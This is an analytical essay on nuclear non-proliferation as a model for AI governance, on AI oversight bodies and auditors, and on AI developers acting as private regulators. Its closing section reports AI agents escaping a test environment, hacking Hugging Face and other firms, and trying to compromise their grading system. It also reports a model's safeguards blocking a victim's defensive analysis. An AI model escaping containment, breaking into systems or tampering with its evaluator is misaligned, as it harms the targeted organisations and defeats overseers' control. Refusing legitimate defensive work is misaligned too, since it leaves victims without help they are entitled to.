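President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that a US president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear-armed countries. There are nine today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa built six weapons, dismantled them and joined in 1991. Although Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) is mostly about the treaty's failures, it calls this record impressive by historical standards.

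Kennedy was describing a danger he wanted to prevent, so the gap between 25 and nine doesn't measure what the treaty achieved. American and Soviet protection of allies, the expense of a weapons programme and revulsion at nuclear weapons could each explain part of the gap. Countries that never wanted a bomb were also the most willing to sign. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to allow for this by estimating how likely each country was to join, and still found that members were less likely to pursue weapons. Their result suggests the treaty works, but it can't show whether exempting five countries was necessary, because nobody has tried a version that exempted none. The treaty shows that a two-tier regime can last for more than half a century, but one case isn't enough to establish how often such regimes last or whether one for another technology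 would.

The disarmament half of the bargain has a worse record. The world had fewer than 40,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated count, puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986 and the total at the start of 2026 at about 12,187, of which the five weapon states own 96 per cent. Most of this 83 per cent fall from the peak came in the 1990s, as the Cold War ended. The total now falls only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use has risen from 9,272 in 2017 to 9,745, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

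India's case shows that the upper tier can relax the rules for a friendly country without amending the treaty. India refused to join the treaty, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which later refused most nuclear trade with any country outside the upper tier that did not accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. India tested again in 1998, and its foreign-policy adviser Jaswant Singh defended the tests in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. In 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers' group to exempt India, after Austria, Ireland and New Zealand dropped their objections.

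India opened more civilian reactors to inspectors in return, which strengthened safeguards. But it kept its military sites closed to them and retained its weapons, now about 190 warheads. It thus obtained the trade that the treaty offers other countries for giving up nuclear weapons. Washington also made the deal because it wanted India as a partner against China and as a customer for reactors.

Countries tired of waiting for disarmament negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 of them voted to adopt in 2017. It bans the weapons for every member, so it has no upper tier. None of the nine nuclear-armed countries took part in the negotiations or has joined, so the ban binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons.

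### The 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review the NPT, and they customarily adopt a final document only if nobody objects. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant at Zaporizhzhia, which its troops had occupied. The 2026 conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, also ended without consensus, the first time three in a row had done so.

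The conference's president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated a short draft early and cut it repeatedly. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) is an eyewitness account of the last day. At midnight Viet issued a near-final text with one paragraph in brackets, which meant that members had not agreed on it. The paragraph said that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran, and Iran refused. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran also objected because the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites, which were under IAEA safeguards. Viet decided not to put the text to the conference, so no country had to block it in public.

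The dispute over Iran was the immediate cause of the failure. The American delegate said his country would have accepted the last draft, and he accused Iran of holding the other members hostage. Chatham House also treats Iran as the primary cause, but adds that another dispute might have ended the conference if this one had not.

The draft had already lost most of its disarmament commitments by then. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first and last versions. Viet had removed or weakened passages on the urgency of disarmament, pledges not to use nuclear weapons first, and a successor to New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, which expired in February. He had also cut the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995 did not entitle the five to keep their weapons indefinitely.

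The UN's comparison doesn't show who asked for each cut. The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for disarmament, blames the five nuclear-weapon states. Flatoff and Kimball, who both work there, say the five cooperated to remove specific commitments even while they quarrelled about everything else. In the association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026), Kimball accuses them of "aggressive diplomatic intimidation tactics" against countries without nuclear weapons, but gives no example of these. The account of the deletions is better supported, because Chatham House also reports that the five forced out calls to begin negotiations. Elbahtimy says many non-weapon states found it hard to see the cuts as anything but heavy lobbying by nuclear-armed countries.

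The five did not get everything they wanted. Most members support the treaty banning nuclear tests, and they kept language endorsing it despite American opposition. Some cuts also served one country rather than all five. The paragraph on North Korea, for example, was apparently cut because Russia objected.

Each weapon state had reasons for resisting new commitments. The American delegation pointed to China's growing arsenal and accused China of a secret test in 2020. It argued that all five share the duty to disarm and should therefore negotiate together. China replied that the country with the largest arsenal was trying to shift its responsibility onto others. By the count of Kristensen and colleagues, Russia's arsenal is slightly larger than America's, and each is more than eight times the size of China's. Russia and China said that Washington had ignored Moscow's offer to observe the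 New START limits for another year. Britain and France joined the United States in calling for talks on transparency and reducing risks.

These reasons have some force, because a weapon state that disarmed alone would be vulnerable to the others, just as a herder who limits grazing on a shared pasture loses out to those who don't. But that is a reason to negotiate, and the five removed a call for negotiations that Article VI already requires of them. They probably did not want new, more urgent wording that other members could quote against them at the next conference, in 2031.

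### Why countries without weapons stay

Countries without nuclear weapons may accept the treaty because it makes them safer. If a country gives up the bomb and inspectors confirm that its neighbours have done the same, it avoids an expensive and dangerous arms race. Argentina and Brazil abstained in the 1968 vote and long condemned the treaty as discriminatory, while each worked on nuclear technology that inspectors could not fully check. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The rivalry that had made restraint risky for them had faded, although the five recognised nuclear-weapon states still had their privileges.

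Other scholars explain membership by pressure from powerful states. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, using rewards and threats. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found that few countries dependent on the United States started nuclear weapons programmes after it adopted a firm sanctions policy in the 1970s. On this view, the treaty has many members because few countries could withstand the pressure to join.

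Security can explain why a government prefers this treaty to none, since a world with nine nuclear-armed countries is probably safer than one with thirty. The government might prefer a treaty that disarmed everyone, and power explains why it doesn't have that option. Members of the 2017 ban reject the five countries' exemption but have stayed in the NPT, because leaving would weaken the restraint on their neighbours without disarming the five.

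The non-weapon states' patience may depend on how the five weapon states behave. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, warned in UN Geneva's *Review of landmark nuclear treaty breaks up without consensus* that the five are wrong to expect others to keep their promises if they don't keep their own. The attacks on Iran could push some members to leave, if they conclude that renouncing the bomb offers no protection from countries that have it, and others to stay, if they conclude that even approaching a bomb invites attack. So far, only North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

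### AI plans built on the nuclear model

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, proposed "something like an IAEA" for AI in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month. Their proposed authority would cover every project above a threshold of capability or computing power. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Robert Trager and colleagues (2023) suggested a body that would certify whole countries. Its member countries could refuse goods made with AI from uncertified countries.

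In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a stricter plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop it. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, along with research that leads towards superintelligence.

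Two other plans would openly leave the frontier to a few states. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, favoured a coalition of democracies that would gain a clear lead in AI, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. He compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and rogue states, while the great powers use threats of sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance.

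| Plan | Who would be exempt | Who would inspect whom |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, for comparison | Five weapon states | The IAEA inspects the other members |
| "IAEA for AI" | Projects below the threshold | An international authority inspects every project above it |
| Certification of countries | Military AI | An international body checks how each country regulates its companies |
| MIRI's draft | No country | A coalition body monitors chips and their use in member countries |
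| Amodei's coalition | Coalition members | No international inspection of the coalition |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | The great powers, in practice | Rivals watch one another, largely through espionage |

An "IAEA for AI" would have to inspect projects in the United States and China, where the most advanced ones are. The real IAEA has no right to enter those countries' nuclear weapons sites. If the two countries also refused to admit AI inspectors, the new agency would police only the countries that were behind. An exemption for military AI could have the same result if a government moved its most capable systems into the armed forces.

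MIRI's draft avoids a formal upper tier, but an equal limit can still favour whoever started early. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or twenty times the proposed limit. The draft would preserve access to current AI applications that are safe, so American and Chinese companies could keep using some models that no other country would be allowed to reproduce with today's methods. The limit might work like the NPT's 1967 cut-off without naming any country. MIRI could reply that this unfairness is small compared with extinction, and that the leaders would give up the most because they would have to stop advancing.

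Countries exempt from an AI restriction would also have a larger private stake in AI than in nuclear weapons. The NPT could promise peaceful technology to everyone because a power reactor and a bomb are different products. A single AI model can write commercial software and find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks, so countries that reserved the most advanced models for themselves would gain income as well as military power. They would therefore have more reason to keep the restriction after the danger had passed. Inspectors would also have to track chips rather than uranium. Some people propose a single international AI project instead, which would remove rivalry between the leading countries but give one organisation control of the most advanced AI.

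### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The United States and China have not agreed to anything like these plans. On 25 and 26 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers. Both governments promised another exchange in or by November.

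On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Six months before the meeting, a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control was among the passages cut from the NPT conference's draft.

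The incident channel needs further work before it can carry useful warnings. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that current relations allow. Trump has since said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

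The dialogue doesn't yet forbid anything, so it creates no exempt tier, and it gives neither country a right to inspect the other. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips under its own law, without offering China a bargain like the NPT's. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department extended those restrictions to some remote use of chips and servers. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

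## Interviews, records and conduct of AI oversight bodies

No international body inspects advanced AI models, so the evidence on how AI overseers behave comes mainly from three offices that Britain, the United States and the European Union have created since 2023. If such an office were pursuing its own interests, we would expect its budget and remit to grow. Its staff might also resist outside review, or claim that nobody else could do their job.

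These signs can all have innocent explanations. A budget may grow because there is more work to do, and an office may be the only one with the right skills. So it matters who asked for each change. Niskanen's budget-maximising bureau seeks its own expansion, but a minister can also impose a new remit that the staff never wanted. Public records show what ministers announced more reliably than what officials requested in private, so they can't rule out lobbying by an agency.

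### Who changed the agencies' money and remits

The British government set up the Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Developers voluntarily let it test their models. It can't block a release or fine anyone.

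In February 2025, Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also announced a new team on criminal misuse, which the institute would run jointly with the Home Office.

The institute's budget has not followed Niskanen's prediction. DSIT plans to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years. That is a cut of 9 per cent, and inflation will further reduce the value of the later payments. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the four-year total of £240 million was part of a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI plan. The same settlement paid for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research, so the government was willing to spend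 much more on other AI work.

In its annual report, DSIT reports that the institute now has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models, and calls it "the leading government capability in the world" for AI safety and security research. Departments usually praise their own work in annual reports, and this praise comes with no planned increase in funding, so it may not show that the institute is trying to look indispensable.

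The American counterpart also began in November 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to be industry's main contact for voluntary testing, to evaluate risks to national security, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The last task requires the center to defend companies whose models it tests. This looks more like capture than bureaucratic ambition, although Lutnick's announcement alone doesn't show that the companies asked for this role.

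In September 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official writing, and the center was renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition of the new term. If Congress adopted a definition broader or narrower than the current one for AI, existing laws could cover different products. The order doesn't specify whether the proposal will be public.

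By then the center had lost two directors in four months. The administration fired the first in April 2026, within days of his appointment. The second, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November the center still had no permanent director. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

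The center also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Nobody has said publicly who made the decision. An agency might do this to avoid scrutiny, but there are also signs that the center was losing control of its own work. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information summarised in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the center.

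A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Two former government officials, who spoke anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others think working closer to the president might bring the center more influence and money.

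The known efforts to enlarge the center came from outside it. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the center in law and authorise funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI also asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. OpenAI may simply want competent tests, but a developer can also benefit if a friendly federal tester makes stricter oversight elsewhere look unnecessary.

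The EU's AI Office is the only one of the three offices with legal power over developers. It is part of the European Commission and started work in 2024. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, did not include the office. It emerged later, as EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information from the developers of these models, evaluate the models, and require developers to change or withdraw them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine.

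The EU's legislators chose that date two years in advance, so the new powers are poor evidence of mission creep. A November 2025 proposal is better evidence because it came from the Commission itself. The Commission wanted the AI Office to replace national authorities as the supervisor of AI products whose maker also developed the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms. It argued that a single supervisor would be more consistent. The same package proposed delaying the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI, which an agency interested only in control would be unlikely to propose.

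Ministers, presidents and legislators made most of the changes in this record, and the Commission's proposal is the clearest case of an overseer seeking a wider remit. But these bodies are very young, and the Civil Aeronautics Board's refusal to admit new airlines became obvious only over decades.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On the day Trump changed the official term for AI, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The heads of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Accord is one page long and has no legal force.

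It asks each company for four layers of protection. Internal controls should monitor what a model can do and stop it from hacking into other systems. A team inside the company should check that the controls work, and an external auditor should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the dates that administration officials and the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will introduce the controls. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, but they only "aim" to have the board committee meet by that date. None of these deadlines had passed when the White House announced them, so the companies'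 compliance is still unknown.

Each company will hire its own auditor and receive the results through its own board. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns that a company that breaks its promises could still face action for deceptive practices, or from the Securities and Exchange Commission if it is publicly traded and has misled investors.

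The Accord could also affect competitors that never signed it. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards. The Accord says that every company training and deploying frontier models should adopt the four layers, and that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law. Even without a law, Arnold & Porter expect that customers could write the standards into contracts and that courts could treat them as a measure of reasonable care.

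Six companies might end up writing rules for the rest of their industry, as dentists did for teeth whitening in North Carolina. Unlike the dentists' rules, the Accord doesn't reserve any activity for its signatories, and a newcomer could comply by hiring an auditor and setting up a board committee. How much the Accord favours large companies will depend on the standards, which the six companies have yet to write.

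Trump announced a second initiative, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members named were the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the head of the federal personnel office, and Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission chair.

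Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* quotes Trump as saying the force will ensure "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". He also said it would deal with consumers, religious groups and AI companies on the government's behalf. A body with this task has a reason to protect the leading American developers, since their success is the easiest way to show that it has succeeded. This also makes Ferguson's position awkward, because his commission is one of the agencies that could act against those developers for breaking the Accord.

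Reports of the announcement give no budget, staff numbers or legal powers for the Force. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member AI safety committee, but he did not name any members or explain what it would do. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon official treats model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy. If he is right, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the Force is taking on too much or doing nothing.

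### What interviews and public comments reveal

People who work on AI policy can describe influence that never appears in official records. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They asked how the AI industry influences policy and what regulatory capture would look like.

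| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shaping which issues policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and taking part in policymaking | 13 |
| Academic capture | Working through academics and think tanks | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from policymakers' respect for prestigious people or firms | 7 |
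| Media capture | Working through the press | 7 |

These counts show which channels experts noticed and don't measure how well each one works. Wei and colleagues showed interviewees a table of possible channels before asking which mattered, so the list probably prompted some of the answers. They found interviewees partly through personal referrals and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Their questions were about industry, so the study was unlikely to detect an agency pursuing its own interests.

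Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most worried that capture might lead to weak rules or none, whereas Stigler's theory is best known for explaining rules that keep newcomers out. One interviewee pointed to attempts to raise the computing threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. The interviews took place before all the changes of name and remit described above, but the fear of weak rules fits what has since happened to the American center.

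Another group of researchers searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of influence and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles can show that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but they are much weaker evidence that those attempts changed a given rule.

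Written comments to regulators leave a more complete record. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They removed duplicates, mass campaigns and very short comments, then used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664. About four in five of the extracted citations were correct when tested against human annotation.

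In comments of the same length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, and civil-society groups cited 2.3 times as many, which suggests that companies were not overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Roughly half of business comments cited the company's own work, but this was no more common than among other organisations. Thirty-eight commenters, including companies, charities and universities, accounted for 55 per cent of all self-citations.

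Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea that industry captures regulators through information. This conclusion is reasonable, but trade associations, which often speak for companies, cited 1.7 times as many sources as businesses did, so the business figures understate what industry as a whole supplies. Companies can also lobby, testify to Congress and talk to the press, and those with good access may have little need to cite sources in comments. The researchers also could not measure whether any of the citations changed a rule.

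The study goes too far in describing civil-society groups as "honest brokers" who widen the choices open to regulators. It did not examine what the citations were for, and a campaigner can cite fifty sources that all support the same demand. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that a central regulator would attract not only AI companies but also teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. These groups might want restrictions that the AI industry would hate and that would do nothing for safety.

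### Auditors as enforcers with interests

Private auditors also have interests that can distort their reports, as an experiment in Gujarat, India, shows. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), covers 473 industrial plants that were required to have their pollution audited. Normally each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

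For about half of the plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants went on to pollute less. The experiment shows that auditors' honesty depends heavily on who chooses them, who pays them and whether anyone checks their work, but it doesn't show how much each contributed, because it changed them all at once.

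Under the Accord, the companies will hire their own auditors, as the Indian plants did before the reform. The auditors' work will also be harder to check than it was in India. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure smoke, but there is still no standard test of how safely an AI agent behaves. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that older tests checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and so could miss a serious mistake along the way.

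State law can remove some of these weaknesses. If a law requires audits, as Illinois has chosen to do, a company can't dismiss its auditor and carry on without one. It might still shop around for a lenient auditor unless someone else chooses for it. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, provided for a state register of AI auditors and a way for the public to report misconduct. A register could help clients avoid bad auditors. But if established auditors gained control over who could join, the register would need watching, since they would profit from keeping the list short.

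Regulatory markets, which Bova and colleagues modelled, would make private enforcement the main form of regulation. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed them in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). Each AI company would choose which licensed regulator to hire. Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, came from the industry that the plan would regulate.

Competition would give private regulators a reason to find cheaper and better tests, but also a reason to win clients through leniency. Clark and Hadfield rely on the government to prevent this leniency by withdrawing licences from regulators that fail. The government could do so only if its own experts were good enough to recognise failure, which would be difficult for a center with $10 million a year and no permanent director.

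The newest version of this idea is embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and can closely examine its models and practices. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has called for them in an essay on pacing AI development. The Associated Press reports that both he and Sam Altman have promoted the work of independent evaluators, but their companies can limit what the evaluators see and can stop using them. Even evaluators who take no money from a developer therefore have a reason not to offend it, because access to unreleased models makes their work valuable.

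Critics also question evaluators' ties to the companies. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, began as part of a research center founded by Paul Christiano. He and METR's own founder, Beth Barnes, had both worked at OpenAI. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had worked at OpenAI before that.

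METR's published account of its funding answers only part of this criticism. METR says it is funded by donations and does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but that companies have given it free access to models and computing credits. If so, developers are not buying its verdicts, although it does depend on their cooperation. Defenders of appointing former AI company employees reply that hardly anyone has learned to test frontier models outside a few companies, so a rule against former employees would exclude most of the people able to do the job. Waiting periods and public declarations of interest would exclude fewer people.

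### Too much power or too little

So far, weakness in these bodies is much better documented than mission creep. The British institute depends on developers' permission, and the American center has lost directors and staff and no longer publishes regularly. The EU's office has serious powers but has held them for only a few months. The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, for which a federal agency runs crash tests, publishes the results and sets national safety standards.

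The largest companies can become entrenched even when the public body is weak. If government testers can't check a developer's claims, those companies' own tests and auditors are likely to become the standard by default. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights nonprofit, asked, in comments to the Associated Press, what role would remain for government testing if companies were encouraged to evaluate themselves.

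A little more self-interest might have helped the American center, CAISI. Carpenter's account of the Food and Drug Administration suggests that an agency can use a strong reputation among scientists and politicians to resist pressure. If the careers of CAISI's officials had depended on such a reputation rather than on White House approval, they would have had more reason, and more ability, to insist on publishing.

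Obernolte's bill could move the center in that direction, since a president would find it harder to reshape an office established by law. The center would also be harder to close. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the center to publish its test results and by setting an expiry date for its legal authority, so that supporters would have to show what it had achieved before Congress renewed it.

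## The conduct of dominant AI firms as private regulators

Many companies build their products on AI models rented over the internet from a handful of developers. The developer decides who may use a model and for what purpose, detects breaches, and imposes the penalty, which is usually loss of access. No public body approves the rules in advance. A customer who objects can complain to the developer or switch to another one.

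### The rules in the contract

Developers' usage policies forbid all customers to use a model for such things as fraud, malware or weapons. The contracts also restrict competition. OpenAI's terms of use, effective December 2024, barred customers from using a model's output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms of June 2025 barred customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". In 2025, Google's terms for developers using its Gemini models barred them from using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services".

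These bans have a safety argument. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on a stronger model's answers, which can copy the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards. But the bans apply to careful competitors as much as to reckless ones. They also don't stop a customer from training a dangerous model in a field where the provider sells nothing, although the provider's usage policy might. They therefore restrict rivals more than equally risky non-rivals. AT&T had similarly mixed motives for banning other companies' telephone equipment, but regulators and courts could overrule that ban.

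Identity checks help a developer enforce both kinds of rule. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using certain advanced models. Zvi reports in *AI #173* that Anthropic also reserves the right to confirm users' identity. The same check can expose a criminal or a competitor's engineer, so we can't tell from the check alone which of them the developer is more worried about.

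### Losing access after a change of owner

In June 2025 Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, said Anthropic had cut off most of its direct access to the Claude models with less than a week's notice. The press had been reporting that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at a TechCrunch event that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also said Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

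OpenAI's purchase fell through. In July another coding company, Cognition, bought what remained of Windsurf after Google had hired its chief executive, and Windsurf got Claude back. This is close to a natural experiment, because the tool could do the same good and harm in June as in July, but its prospective owner had changed. Users with their own Anthropic accounts could also reach Claude through Windsurf throughout. Anthropic may really have been short of capacity, but it still had to choose which customer to cut, and it chose one that was about to join a rival.

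OpenAI did something similar later, in August 2026, when it gave notice that it would end access for Cursor, another coding tool, after SpaceX bought the company. SpaceX also owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. The proposed cut-off date of 12 November gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare. An independent coding tool with the same features would carry the same risk of misuse, so this decision, too, falls harder on a rival. OpenAI might reasonably worry that the owner of a popular coding tool could collect its models' answers and train on them. That would mainly be a reason to protect its own technology, though, and American law seldom requires a company to supply its competitors.

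Anthropic separated the two motives more clearly in August 2025, when it cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's staff had broken the ban on competing uses, but that OpenAI could still use Claude to test safety and compare models, as was common in the industry.

The following month, Anthropic barred companies that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from places it doesn't serve, such as China, even if they operate elsewhere. It argued that such companies could be forced to share data with their governments and could use Claude to compete with American developers. This rule is broader than the Windsurf decision, because it covers a Chinese-owned retailer as well as a Chinese AI laboratory. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would reduce revenue by the "low hundreds of millions of dollars". The security motive is more believable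 here because Anthropic was willing to turn away customers who were not competitors. But half ownership is a rough measure of danger, and the rule also holds back some of Anthropic's lowest-priced competitors, as do the chip-export controls it supports.

### Who gets the most dangerous capabilities

Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to advanced hacking abilities in different ways in 2026. In April Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to selected organisations for defensive work. They included Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all develop their own models. In September OpenAI limited the full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers and released a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic's decision to admit three of its largest rivals suggests that these rules were not meant to hurt competitors.

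Small organisations bear more of the burden, including some that need the abilities for defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, Claude's safeguards blocked Hugging Face from using it to analyse the attack. Hugging Face turned to GLM, an open Chinese model, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*. The article concludes that Anthropic wants others to disarm while it stays armed. A simpler explanation is that the safeguards could not distinguish a victim's questions from an attacker's.

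Staged access can still entrench established companies, even if no one intends it. A security firm chosen for early access can find flaws that competitors without access can't, and may win their customers. The developer that picks the early users has no obvious reason to hurry the wider release if its most important clients already have access.

### The summer's incidents and the call to slow down

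The Hugging Face attack also started a dispute over whether the leading developers should slow down together. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide to the legal risks by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 agents escaped OpenAI's test environment in July. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, and they tried to compromise the system that was grading them.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that other developers then reported break-ins by their own models. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a case on 5 August. Gemini had broken into three companies in May, but Google reported this only in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal.

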